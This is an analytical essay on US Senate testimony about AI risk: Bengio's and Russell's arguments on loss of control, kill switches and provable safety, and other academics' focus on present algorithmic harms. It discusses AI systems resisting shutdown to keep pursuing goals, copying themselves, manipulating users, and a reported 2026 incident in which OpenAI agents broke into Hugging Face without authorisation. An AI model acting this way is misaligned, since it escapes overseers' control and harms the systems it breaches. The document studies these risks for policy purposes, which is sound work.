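Ten weeks after Marcus testified, computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell appeared before the same subcommittee. They were more worried about AI becoming too capable than about it being unreliable. Bengio had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for work on deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Russell had co-written the standard AI textbook. Four days before the hearing, seven AI companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. Bengio and Russell wanted binding rules instead, and supported licensing, outside testing and a new national agency.

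### Why Bengio feared losing control

Bengio wrote in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) that he used to think human-level AI, which can match people at most mental tasks, was a few decades to a century away. After ChatGPT, he revised his estimate to between a few years and a couple of decades. He worried most about the short end of that range because he thought scientists and governments would probably need more than five years to prepare. He also expected AI to pass the human level soon after reaching it, since computers can share what they learn and copy themselves. ChatGPT had taken in more text within months than a person could read in tens of thousands of lifetimes.

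His argument that people could lose control of AI starts from the distinction between a system's goals and its ability to achieve them. Developers can improve the ability without improving the goals. The goals that even well-meaning developers give to AI have gaps, as contracts do. No contract covers every circumstance, so a company can follow the letter of one and still defeat its purpose. Nobody knows how to specify a goal so that a system reliably does what its designers intended, a difficulty researchers call the alignment problem.

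Bengio pointed out that a system can't finish its task if someone switches it off. A capable system with almost any goal may therefore conclude that it has to stay on, which would give it a reason to stop people from interfering, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. Developers also tend to find loopholes only after a system has exploited them. This is tolerable when a chatbot insults a user, but Bengio thought society might get only a few chances with a system more capable than people.

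Critics have mostly attacked the step about survival. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, Zador and LeCun (2019) argued that animals want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that intelligence alone does not bring them. Russell usually replies that a robot sent to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is off. He is right that a goal can provide this reason without any instinct, but his example doesn't show how strong the reason would be in a real system, or that training could not remove it.

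Bengio's account of how software could do physical harm is less convincing. He asked whether it would be impossible for a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account to copy itself to other computers, earn money by fraud, hire people or design a biological weapon, and answered that strong guarantees would be hard to give. This is a reasonable safety test for a very dangerous machine, but it gives little indication of how likely the harm is, and he assumed much of his conclusion by supposing that the AI is superhuman at hacking and persuasion. Bengio accepted that the most extreme risks were very uncertain, but he leaned towards caution because so much was at stake.

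### Four factors that governments can influence

Bengio grouped the conditions for a major AI disaster under four headings and suggested ways for governments to act on each.

| Factor | What it covers | Bengio's illustration | What a government could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Who can use or change powerful AI, and under what rules | Very few people may fly passenger jets, and only after checks on their skill and trustworthiness | License companies and people; restrict copies of the most capable models |
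| Alignment | Whether a system acts as its operators intend and within society's values | A face-recognition system that works much worse on Black people's faces | Require independent audits and safety documents; ban powerful systems that are not convincingly safe |
| Intellectual power | The algorithms, computing power and data behind a system | ChatGPT's rapid learning from a large part of the internet's text | Register models trained with more than a set amount of computing power; keep track of training data |
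| Scope of action | What a system can affect, directly or through people | A system that controls weapons can do more damage than one that controls a building's heating | Limit access to the internet and other tools; tie social media accounts to people who have shown identification |

The scheme covers present harms as well as catastrophic ones. A biased loan system, for example, is an alignment failure with a narrow scope of action. The scheme also lets a government make up for weakness in one area by being stricter in another, for example by allowing a poorly understood system to run only without internet access.

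According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, Bengio told Blumenthal that by his calculations, the right regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps 100 times less likely. He did not show the calculations, so it is safer to treat the number as a rough guess. Making the dangerous condition in each of the four factors about 3.2 times less likely would be enough, since 3.2⁴ is about 100, but only if the factors were independent and a disaster needed all of them. They are not independent, because a very capable system might extend its own reach by breaking into other computers, and a thief who stole a model could get around the limits on both access and scope. Bengio added that regulation would not bring the risk to zero, especially from people who ignore the rules.

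Some of his written proposals were more drastic than anything he said aloud. In one, he called for strict requirements or outright bans on very advanced AI built with methods that might give it goals of its own, until there was clear evidence of safety. He gave the example of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. ChatGPT's last training stage already used a form of it, so a ban could have stopped most of the leading companies' next models, depending on what regulators counted as "very advanced".

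### Licences, safety research and defensive laboratories

Bengio asked for urgent work in three areas, preferably within months. One was national and international rules, including licences, independent audits, legal liability for harm, and criminal penalties for developing or using systems with dangerous capabilities. He thought AI should face closer scrutiny than medicines, transport or nuclear power. Since nobody could say what rules would be needed in three years, he recommended a law with broad aims and details that regulators could change. His model was Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, a bill that lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

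Bengio also wanted the world to spend at least as much on AI safety as on making AI more capable, but no senator asked who would pay. Russell told the hearing that about $10 billion a month was going into start-ups trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). At that rate, Bengio's target would have come to about $120 billion a year.

Bengio also asked for laboratories that would prepare defences against rogue AI, because he expected some people to break any rules. Experts in AI, national security, and biological and chemical weapons would work together there. The laboratories would be non-profit, highly secure and spread across several countries, and governments would oversee them jointly. He wanted more than one because nobody knew which approach would work, and because a country with sole control of a superhuman AI might stop being a democracy. He suggested starting with the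 G7 group of rich democracies or the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, while agreeing basic safety rules with every country, beginning with China.

Defenders would probably need powerful AI themselves, and Bengio told the Senate Judiciary Committee that they would have to avoid creating the problem they were trying to solve. He also wanted safety research to be open but thought some work on countermeasures should be classified. It would often be hard to decide which results to classify, since a method for detecting a rogue system, for instance, might also show someone how to build one that escapes detection.

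Bengio's most immediate advice was to stop releasing large pretrained models for anyone to download. Training one from scratch cost about $100 million, he said, but adapting a released model to a task such as posting as an internet troll was very cheap. He had supported open-source software throughout his career and thought only a tiny minority of it was dangerous. He wanted government to define what counted as dangerous and to have models checked before release. He also wanted universities to set up ethics boards for AI research, as they have in biology and medicine, because a wealthy criminal could scale up code that a university had published.

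Developers did not follow this advice, and the US government did not require them to. Meta released Llama 3 in 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, found too little evidence to justify restricting open models and recommended monitoring them. Open models also give outside scientists the access that Marcus had asked for, so a ban would have made independent research harder. Bengio's argument gets stronger as models become more capable, since nobody can recall a released model.

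### Russell on machines with the wrong objectives

Russell began with how developers build AI. For most of the field's history, engineers designed systems part by part and could usually predict what a change would do. Now they train a network with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, making small changes to those numbers until the network performs better. Anyone with access can look at the numbers, but Russell explained in *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023) that it is largely impossible to work out what they mean.

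Russell's best evidence that developers can miss flaws in AI systems came from the board game Go. His research group studied programs rated more than 1,000 points above the best human player and found that an average player could beat them with an odd but legal style of play that would not trouble a human opponent. The programs had seemed to understand Go far better than people do. If developers can't tell when an apparently superhuman skill is flawed, good test results are weak evidence that a system will be safe in new situations.

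The main problem Russell had studied was what he called the King Midas problem, after the king in Greek myth who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold and then couldn't eat. In AI, the problem arises when people give a machine a fixed objective that leaves out something they care about. The machine finds the most effective way to achieve the objective and may sacrifice what was left out. A more capable machine will find more ways to do so.

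He used social media as his example. A company sets its ranking algorithm to get as many clicks as possible. The algorithm can do this by finding posts that suit the user, or by gradually changing the user into someone whose clicks are easier to predict. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user clicks on 30 posts a day when the feed matches their tastes, or 3,000 in 100 days. If the feed instead pushed angrier posts for the first 20 days, the user would click only 20 times a day in that period, but would then have narrower tastes and click 45 times a day for the other 80 days. The total would be 400 + 3,600 = 4,000 clicks. An algorithm that maximises the total would follow the second plan, even though nobody programmed it to change anyone's opinions.

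In his spoken statement, Russell said as fact that algorithms had learned to manipulate users and polarise societies. He was more careful in writing, saying that theory and simulations suggested this, that "common sense" linked extreme views with predictability, and that researchers couldn't run large experiments because companies kept their data secret. Two days after the hearing, the journal *Science* published one such experiment, which academics had run with Meta's cooperation. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for about three months around the 2020 election and found no significant effect on polarisation. The experiment doesn't rule out slower changes or effects on society as a whole, but it counts against citing social media as a proven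 case of the King Midas problem.

Russell thought the problem was worse with language models because nobody chooses their objectives. The models learn to imitate human writing, and people write to persuade, sell, win votes or find a partner, so a model might pick up these goals too. He cited Sydney, the Microsoft chatbot that Marcus had also discussed, which kept returning to declarations of love however often a journalist changed the subject. He wrote that if hundreds of millions of people talked to a chatbot with a hidden goal of persuasion, it could shift public opinion without anyone intending it to, for example by making Americans more hostile to China. Sydney's behaviour is consistent with the hypothesis that models pick up human goals, but a model could also produce love letters by continuing a familiar kind of story, without pursuing any goal.

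Russell then asked how people could keep power forever over machines more capable than themselves. The mathematician Alan Turing had warned in 1951 that machines would probably take control once they surpassed human abilities. Russell said it was as if aliens had emailed to announce their arrival and humanity had sent an out-of-office reply.

Russell's own research suggests that a machine should be unsure what people want. He, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out a simple case in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). A robot is considering an action worth *U* to a person, but it does not know *U*. It can act at once, which is worth the average value of *U*; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or wait for the person, who will allow the action only if *U* is positive. Suppose *U* has a 60 per cent chance of being 10 and a 40 per cent chance of being −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 ×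 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does better by leaving the person in charge of the switch.

The robot loses this incentive if it is certain about what the person wants, and the incentive weakens if the person makes mistakes. The result applies to a machine whose designers have built in the right kind of uncertainty, but Russell says nobody can inspect a language model and find out what its objectives are.

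### Where the $14 quadrillion came from

To explain why companies would not slow down by themselves, Russell estimated that AGI would be worth at least $14 quadrillion. He imagined using it to give everyone on Earth a respectable standard of living, which would mean roughly a tenfold rise in world output. The $14 quadrillion is the net present value of the extra income, which counts future money as worth less than money today.

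Russell did not state the discount rate, the yearly percentage by which later money counts for less. A rate of 5 per cent reproduces his figure. World output was about $76 trillion in 2016, so a tenfold rise adds 9 × 76 = $684 trillion a year. The present value of extra income that lasts forever is the yearly amount divided by the discount rate, and 684 ÷ 0.05 gives about $13,700 trillion. *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* (2023), sent to a federal advisory committee the month after the hearing, calls the calculation plausible and traces it to Russell's 2019 book, *Human Compatible*.

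The estimate depends heavily on the discount rate. It would be about $23 quadrillion at 3 per cent and about $10 quadrillion at 7 per cent. It also assumes that the whole rise happens immediately. If the rise came 20 years later, the value at 5 per cent would fall to about $5 quadrillion. Russell's "at least" was therefore too strong, and in writing he had said "about". He also did not subtract the cost of building AGI or the expected cost of the catastrophe he was warning about.

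His point about incentives still holds after all of these corrections. Even a 1 per cent chance of $5 quadrillion is worth $50 trillion, hundreds of times the $120 billion a year that investors were then putting in. No single company could keep all of the gains, but a small share would be enough to justify enormous spending.

### Russell's four rules

Russell had four specific rules for Congress:

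- People would have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a person or a machine.
- Nobody could use algorithms that can decide to kill human beings, particularly with nuclear weapons.
- AI systems would need a kill switch, which must be activated if a system breaks into other computers or copies itself.
- Regulators would recall any system that breaks the rules, for anything from defaming a real person to helping terrorists build biological weapons.

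The first rule is easiest to apply to a company's own chatbot, which can identify itself. Russell admitted that short machine-written text is very difficult to recognise if someone wants to hide its origin. He supported a proposal for developers to keep an encrypted store of everything their models produce, so that a social media platform could check a post against it without seeing private conversations. This would not catch text from a downloaded model running on someone's own computer.

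Recall was the measure he cared about most, and he repeated it when Hawley asked for his top recommendations. He argued that no government agency could match the money going into AI, but that the threat of recall would make companies spend their own money on safety. A company would have to keep a recalled system off the market until it could show that the system would never break the same rule again. Companies that didn't understand their systems well enough to show this would have to redesign them or go out of business.

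Read literally, this proposal would have removed every large language model from the market in 2023. Russell wrote that the final stage of ChatGPT's training made dangerous answers less frequent but did not eliminate them, and he listed several people whom the chatbot had defamed. He told the senators that developers might say preventing such answers was too hard, but "This is no excuse." Russell did not discuss having a regulator set a maximum failure rate for each kind of harm, close to zero for biological weapons and higher for defamation. That could give developers much of the same incentive.

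### Would a kill switch stop a copied system?

The kill switch could be triggered too late, because once a system has copied itself to other computers, switching off the original leaves the copies running. The switch would work best between a system's first break-in and its first successful copy, and that period might be short. The largest models need so many specialised chips that few places could run a copy, but smaller ones can run on ordinary equipment.

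Somebody also has to notice that the trigger has occurred. The Straits Times' *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology* recounted how, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, programs that can take actions on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Russell's rule describes just this kind of event. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack took place between 11 and 13 July, but the company did not find out until 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Until then, OpenAI would have had no reason to press the switch. A rule on kill switches would also need to include a duty to monitor agents and keep records that tie each action to a system.

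Russell had a more ambitious answer to copying. Computers currently run almost any program unless security software recognises it as harmful. He wanted them to refuse any program unless they could first prove it was safe. Criminals would then have to make their own hardware, which he thought would cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars.

Under Russell's scheme, developers could supply a safety proof with each program, and checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one. The scheme therefore wouldn't need a general method for deciding whether every possible program is safe, which cannot exist. AI models are a harder problem because they consist mostly of billions of numbers, which a short, harmless program loads and multiplies. The danger lies in those numbers, so the proof would have to cover the neural network itself. Billions of existing computers would also keep running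 unproven code for years.

### Can anyone prove that an AI system is safe?

Russell told the senators that developers would eventually build AI that is "provably safe and beneficial", and that Congress could then require it. He preferred mathematical guarantees to companies' best efforts. He cited nuclear power as a precedent, saying he believed its safety standard had gone from one major accident in 10,000 years to one in a million years, and then one in 10 million.

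In 2009, a team in Australia proved mathematically that about 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, did what their specification required. Neural networks are harder to verify than ordinary software. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved safety properties of networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions, each with 300 artificial neurons. They also showed that this kind of problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method avoids a steep increase in effort as networks grow. The ChatGPT model that Russell described had 175 billion adjustable numbers.

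Better methods might narrow that gap, but someone must also define "safe" mathematically. This is possible for two aircraft that must stay a certain distance apart, but much harder for a chatbot that must not help terrorists, because the same answer about a virus might help a doctor or a terrorist. Dickson (2024) added in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to symbols, so a proof about physical events is only as reliable as the model of the world it uses.

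Supporters have adjusted the idea in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), which Bengio and Russell co-wrote. The paper proposes a model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that checks the AI against both. It allows for guarantees of different strengths, including an upper limit on the probability of harm. Such a limit is closer to Russell's own nuclear example, since an accident rate of one in 10 million years is an estimate of risk rather than proof that an accident can't happen.

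Lawmakers have to decide what to require before such methods exist. Proof of safety looks achievable for narrow systems and for some of the software around an AI model, such as the controls on what it can access. A law requiring it for general chatbots would currently amount to a ban. Russell did not ask for such a law immediately. He said the country needed "real regulation and a pervasive culture of safety" until provably safe systems arrived.

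### What the senators asked about

*Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the hearing spent "a surprising amount" of time on existential risk. But in the first round of questions, nobody asked the professors how people might lose control of AI. Blumenthal asked about elections, and Hawley spent his time on Google's stake in Anthropic. Klobuchar asked about fake political videos, telephone scams and access to social media data, and Blackburn about privacy and musicians' livelihoods.

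Russell suggested putting a big red frame around machine-generated images in political material. He said AI could study everything a person had posted online and write disinformation tailored to that person, and that it could do this for a million people "before lunch". Bengio wanted penalties for counterfeiting people to be at least as severe as those for counterfeiting money. When Hawley asked whether companies should pay for the personal data they train on, Bengio replied that it was often impossible to trace an AI's answer to a particular source.

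Bengio and Russell were less reliable further from their own field. To show that existing laws went unenforced, Russell estimated that companies made hundreds of billions of illegal automated calls a year, possibly a trillion. A trillion would mean about eight calls a day for every person in the United States. Nobody challenged the figure, and Blackburn suggested that it was happening every day.

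At the start of the second round, Blumenthal asked whether humans could develop countermeasures to superhuman AI. He said he thought all the witnesses agreed that such AI was perhaps only a couple of years away. Bengio corrected him, saying it could be a few years or a couple of decades. Hawley then turned to Taiwan's chip factories and the pay of Kenyan workers who had screened violent text for ChatGPT. Later, Blumenthal asked about safety brakes, accident reporting and open models. All three witnesses nodded when he proposed requiring companies to report serious failures.

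Bengio and Russell both made strong claims that a sceptical questioner could have tested, but no senator asked Bengio how he had calculated his factor of 100 or asked Russell whether anyone could really prove a language model safe. Amodei, the third witness, was unlikely to question these claims because he also thought AI was becoming dangerous.

### How the forecasts have held up

Bengio's main forecast, "a few years to a couple of decades", is hard to test because the range is so wide. It cannot be proved wrong until the 2040s, and the five-year version that worried him most runs until July 2028. He gave a narrower range in his statement to the federal advisory committee, where he expected misuse of AI to threaten democracy and national security directly within one to three years, which means by August 2026.

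The attack on Hugging Face happened within that period. The agents acted without permission, so it was not misuse in his sense and fits better with his warning that loss of control could emerge in as little as a few years. It was still far from the permanent loss of control he described, since OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them.

Russell was more cautious about the technology. He thought that larger models and more data would probably not lead to AGI without several conceptual breakthroughs, including a consistent picture of the world, cumulative learning, and planning over long periods. He wrote that language models in 2023 could not deliberate before answering and still got long additions wrong. Since OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, however, leading models have worked through problems at length before they answer, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face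 carried out a complicated operation. The newer models still use language models at their core, so progress has required less change in approach than Russell's list suggested. Russell had allowed that he might be wrong. He told a story in which the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic power as "moonshine" in 1933 and Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next morning.

Russell's assessment of China has not held up. He had visited its main AI institutions a month before the hearing and told Blumenthal that they mostly built inferior copies of American systems and were not close to matching the United States in areas such as reasoning. He named Britain as the nearest competitor. Eighteen months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its R1 model performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests. This weakens the case for controls that only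 the United States enforces and supports Bengio's argument for agreeing on safety rules with China.

### Their positions in 2025 and 2026

Both men have since asked for more than they did at the hearing. In October 2025 they signed a public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks) until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Bengio had already suggested in 2023 that governments ban powerful systems that were not convincingly safe. The statement puts the burden of proof at an earlier stage than Russell's recall rule, which would have acted on systems after release.

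In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to develop trustworthy AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) describes its approach, a proposed "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and answer questions but have no goals of its own. In his testimony Bengio had discussed limiting what a system can do, whereas this design leaves out the goals that might make it resist control. Such a system might still be dangerous if people acted on its answers, or if a developer connected it to tools that let it act.

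In September 2026, Canada and Germany together gave LawZero 300 million Canadian dollars, according to The Straits Times. This is the closest thing so far to the non-profit, multinational research Bengio asked senators for, though it is tiny compared with his target of matching industry spending on more capable AI. A committee that invites him again should mention LawZero alongside his university post.

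The day before the announcement, Bengio told AFP that humanity was "losing control" of AI and needed safeguards like those on nuclear weapons. He now described agents that can break through computer security as the central threat. He said the destruction of humanity was an extreme possibility, but that even shutting down a banking system would be very serious. President Trump had dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes" the day before the interview. Bengio repeated his warning in November in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

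## Academics who put present harms first

Other academics told Congress to start with software that already makes decisions about people. They gave few examples of chatbots and were more concerned with programs that help a judge decide whom to jail before trial, an employer choose whom to interview, or a state agency decide how much care a disabled person gets. Such programs can do serious harm even if AI never becomes more capable.

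Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, made this case to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee on 8 March 2023, two months before Marcus testified. He urged Congress to turn the ideas in the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into law. The Biden administration had issued the Blueprint, a set of non-binding principles, in October 2022, and Venkatasubramanian had helped develop it while he was a White House adviser.

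### How decision systems go wrong

These programs often use machine learning, which derives rules from past data. Like Russell, Venkatasubramanian (2023) pointed out that developers often can't say why such a system gave a particular answer. He also described several ways it can fail.

| Cause of failure | Example |
|---|---|
| The system draws the wrong conclusion | Cameras in a company's delivery vans marked drivers down when other cars cut them off, and the drivers lost bonuses |
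| Past data reflect unequal treatment | A health-care program gave racially biased results because it relied on past spending |
| The system meets people unlike those in its data | Disabled law students feared that exam-monitoring software would flag them for taking longer breaks or using screen readers |
| The system's results become its next data | A policing program kept sending officers back to districts they already visited regularly |
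| Nobody can see how the system decides | A benefits program changed its criteria invisibly, and people lost benefits because of data-entry errors |

The benefits errors came to light only after people demanded an explanation and got one.

The health-care example comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues. They examined a program that hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program used the predicted cost of each patient's care as a measure of need. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how ill Black patients were. Among patients at the score for automatic enrolment, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. The researchers calculated that correcting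 the bias would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent.

This program would probably have passed an ordinary accuracy test, because it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Its developers had chosen the wrong thing to predict, which is a small version of Russell's King Midas problem. Researchers who study present harms and those who study future ones are sometimes describing the same kind of fault.

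The policing example works differently. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug crime, but police have recorded 60 offences in one and 40 in the other. If a program sends every patrol to the district with more recorded offences, and each patrol records one more, the totals after 100 patrols will be 160 and 40, and the program will seem to have been right. Venkatasubramanian presented this as having happened to a system in use, but one of the two sources he cited, Lum and Isaac (2016), was a simulation. It ran a policing program on old drug-crime records from Oakland, California, to see where the program would have sent officers.

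### Testing, explanations and a human alternative

Venkatasubramanian wanted independent experts to test automated systems for safety, effectiveness and discrimination before release and regularly afterwards. Organisations would have to say who was responsible for a system, what harm it might do and how they would reduce that harm. They would also have to tell people when an algorithm was involved in a decision and explain the result. Private companies and government agencies would both have to report on all this.

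He also wanted people to be able to reach a human being when a system failed. His example was an identity check that people had to pass to get government benefits. It relied partly on facial recognition, which worked badly for people with darker skin, and there was no other way to apply. Some people waited on the phone for hours to speak to someone.

This approach regulates the use of AI, whereas Marcus's would have regulated large releases, so the two would cover different systems. A state benefits program might serve only a few thousand people, far fewer than Marcus's threshold for review, and still leave some of them without care. Venkatasubramanian also noted that many products sold as AI use statistical methods that are decades old. A licensing law for the most advanced models would not cover them.

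Like Marcus, he did not propose a standard for how many errors a regulator should accept. Any such standard would have to vary by use, since a wrong film recommendation matters much less than a wrong bail decision. He also asked Congress to fund research that combines computer science with the social sciences and humanities. Researchers of this kind, along with journalists and campaigners, had uncovered all the failures he listed.

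### Audits and incentives

The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee returned to the subject on 8 November 2023. *The Philosophy of AI* (2023) lists three witnesses, all professors: Shannon Vallor, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh; Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology; and Margaret Hu, a law professor at William & Mary.

Vallor, who had worked for technology companies as well as universities, argued that people in a democracy should not have to live under powers that decide their basic opportunities but that they cannot see, approve or hold to account. Vallor (2023) thought AI had become such a power, sometimes because no suitable law existed but more often because nobody was enforcing existing laws.

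As an example of the harm it could do, she briefly cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. The Dutch tax authority used a program to score claims for the risk of error or fraud, and lacking Dutch nationality could raise a claimant's score. Officials wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud and demanded large repayments. The government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

Vallor recommended three measures, starting with systems that help public officials make decisions:

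- Developers would assess a system's likely effects on fundamental rights before anyone used it, with help from the people it would affect.
- Independent auditors would check high-risk systems throughout their working lives, since a small change in how people use a system can change its results.
- People whom a system had harmed would get better ways to challenge decisions and obtain compensation.

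An assessment should have caught the Dutch program's use of nationality, but it might not have prevented the worst of the harm, because officials also followed a harsh rule under which a small mistake could cost a family its whole benefit. Congress would have to look at the rules around a program as well as the program itself. Vallor's third measure would have helped more, since families could have contested the repayments earlier.

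When companies avoid responsibility, she said, politicians are at fault rather than the companies, just as an owner is at fault when an unleashed dog chases a child on a bicycle. She argued that companies follow the incentives the law gives them, so Congress should change those incentives.

Vallor argued that Congress can begin regulating AI before it knows exactly what will work, as it did with steamboats, whose boilers exploded in ways that even experts often could not predict. The federal government began regulating them in 1838. Its first attempts did not solve the problem, but it adjusted the rules over several decades until they did. But everyone could see a steamboat explode, whereas a person who doesn't get a job interview may never learn that software rejected the application. The comparison therefore works only if the law also requires organisations to tell people when they use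 AI, as Venkatasubramanian had proposed.

Vallor also feared that praise for "superhuman" AI would make people lose confidence in their ability to govern themselves. She criticised Bengio for calling a system superhuman if it outperforms people on a wide range of tasks, because this leaves out conscience, love and responsibility. Bengio's phrase is a thin description of humanity, but this is a weak objection to his warnings, because a system that outperformed people at hacking and persuasion would be more dangerous if it had no conscience. Her evidence for the loss of confidence came mostly from the writings of earlier philosophers and computer scientists, and is much weaker than the false arrests and lost jobs she mentioned elsewhere.

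### When AI works and workers still lose

Acemoglu described a harm that can occur even when a system works perfectly. New technology can automate people's tasks or create new ones for them. In the decades after the Second World War it did both, and wages rose for most groups. Acemoglu (2023) argued that since about 1980, companies had used digital technology too much to automate tasks and too little to create new ones, so many workers without a degree had lost income.

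Acemoglu cited two studies he had done with the economist Pascual Restrepo. In the first, they compared local areas of the United States and found that employment and wages fell more where industry adopted robots faster. They estimated that one extra robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4 per cent. In the second, they compared demographic groups and found that real wages had fallen for almost all the groups doing routine work in industries that automated quickly. He told the committee that automation explained more than half of the rise in US wage inequality, and perhaps as much as three-quarters.

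These figures are about robots and office software, and Acemoglu said they predated modern AI. His evidence on AI was thinner. In the late 2010s, workplaces with tasks that AI could automate were among the first to adopt it, and they also cut back on hiring. He added that employers often used AI to monitor workers closely, which was bad for the workers and did little for productivity.

Audits would miss the problem Acemoglu described, because the software itself is not faulty. He wanted the government to steer research towards tools that help workers. MeriTalk's *Hill Witnesses Call for Creation of Federal AI Agency* reported his proposal for a new federal agency, similar to the National Institutes of Health, with its own experts and research money. It would fund technology, unlike the safety regulator Marcus wanted.

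Such an agency would have trouble telling helpful tools from harmful ones. Acemoglu's example of a helpful tool was a system that draws on similar cases to let an electrician diagnose rare faults. The same system might let an employer replace an experienced electrician with a cheaper one. The effect on wages would depend on how employers used the tool and how much new work it created, and a research agency could control neither.

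### Public education and the cost of waiting

Ayanna Howard, dean of engineering at Ohio State University, testified to the Joint Economic Committee on 4 June 2024. She had also founded Zyrobotics, a company that makes educational products for children. Her written testimony included no cases of an algorithm refusing someone a job or a benefit. She was more worried that Americans did not understand AI well enough to use it at work or recognise its risks (Howard, 2024).

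She asked for a national investment in AI education, from early schooling to training for working adults. Her model was the National Defense Education Act of 1958, which Congress passed after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik. She also supported federal regulation, partly because states were writing separate rules for a technology that crosses their borders. She wrote that some companies would ignore the rules and pay the fines, but they would at least face a consequence.

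Howard came closest to discussing a present harm when she answered questions about fake political advertisements. She told Klobuchar that realistic fakes would influence voters, "guaranteed a hundred percent" (Miller, 2024, *Transcript*), but gave no evidence for such a strong claim. She also agreed that people might miss a small disclaimer, saying that nobody reads consent forms either.

AI education might help a voter who sees a fake video, but it can't do much for someone rejected by a hidden scoring system. It also appeals to people who oppose the rules that Vallor and Venkatasubramanian wanted. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, "wholeheartedly" endorsed Howard's call for AI education at the same hearing. He had already asked Congress for a moratorium on burdensome new AI regulation. Congress could fund classes as a substitute for regulation, although Howard asked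 for both.

Another witness, the hospital doctor Brian Miller, raised a serious objection to strict rules on the use of AI. He said that care from humans alone was often poor and unsafe, and that he most feared failing to use AI to improve it. If a program makes fewer mistakes than an overworked doctor, keeping it out of hospitals will harm patients. The academics who listed AI failures rarely said how often people made the same mistakes. The testing they demanded can meet this objection if examiners compare each system with what it would replace, including for the groups the system serves worst. Hospitals could also begin with a small trial, so that patients don't have to wait for a perfect system.

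### Does talk of extinction distract Congress?

Vallor accused some AI companies of using distant dangers to avoid responsibility for present ones. In 2022 and 2023, she said, several had cut or closed the teams working on the ethics and safety of their existing products. Many of these companies then adopted the label "AI safety", and several sought government and philanthropic money to study the risks of future models. Meanwhile, many AI leaders warned that regulation would slow their efforts to protect the public. Vallor considered many claims about human extinction "wildly exaggerated and scientifically unsound".

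Acemoglu made a related complaint, that the emphasis on general intelligence distracts people from more useful tools. He doubted that AGI was feasible within the next several decades, while Bengio thought human-level AI might be only a few years away. This difference explains much of the dispute, since money spent preparing for a machine that is 50 years off could do more good elsewhere. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026 makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as a problem for the distant future, though it did not show that extinction is likely.

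Whether talk of extinction suits large companies depends on how Congress responds. A research subsidy or a voluntary promise would suit them, but Russell's recall rule, which could have taken their products off the market, would not. In 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047, which was mainly about catastrophic harm. The cuts Vallor described show that companies gave ethics teams less priority, but they don't show that fear of extinction was the reason.

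Leach analysed six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024 and concluded that senators largely ignored existing harms such as discrimination and environmental damage. On her account, optimism about AI drew attention away from these harms more than fear did. She attributed the neglect mainly to three ideas from industry witnesses: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that its development serves American values. She cited Russell's $14 quadrillion estimate as an example of the first.

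Leach's method cannot show what caused the senators' views, because she grouped passages by theme and chose examples to illustrate them. She also gave the number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another. The senators' first questions to Bengio and Russell were mostly about present harms, such as scams and loss of privacy, though not the harms Leach or Venkatasubramanian stressed.

Bengio and Russell had raised present harms themselves, including biased face recognition and defamation. This only partly answers Vallor, since a witness can mention discrimination and still persuade Congress to spend its limited time on something else.

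### Experiments on the distraction claim

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best direct evidence. It reports three online survey experiments that political scientists at the University of Zurich ran with a total of 10,800 participants. Some participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, while others saw headlines about its immediate harms or its benefits. The researchers then asked participants how worried they were about different risks.

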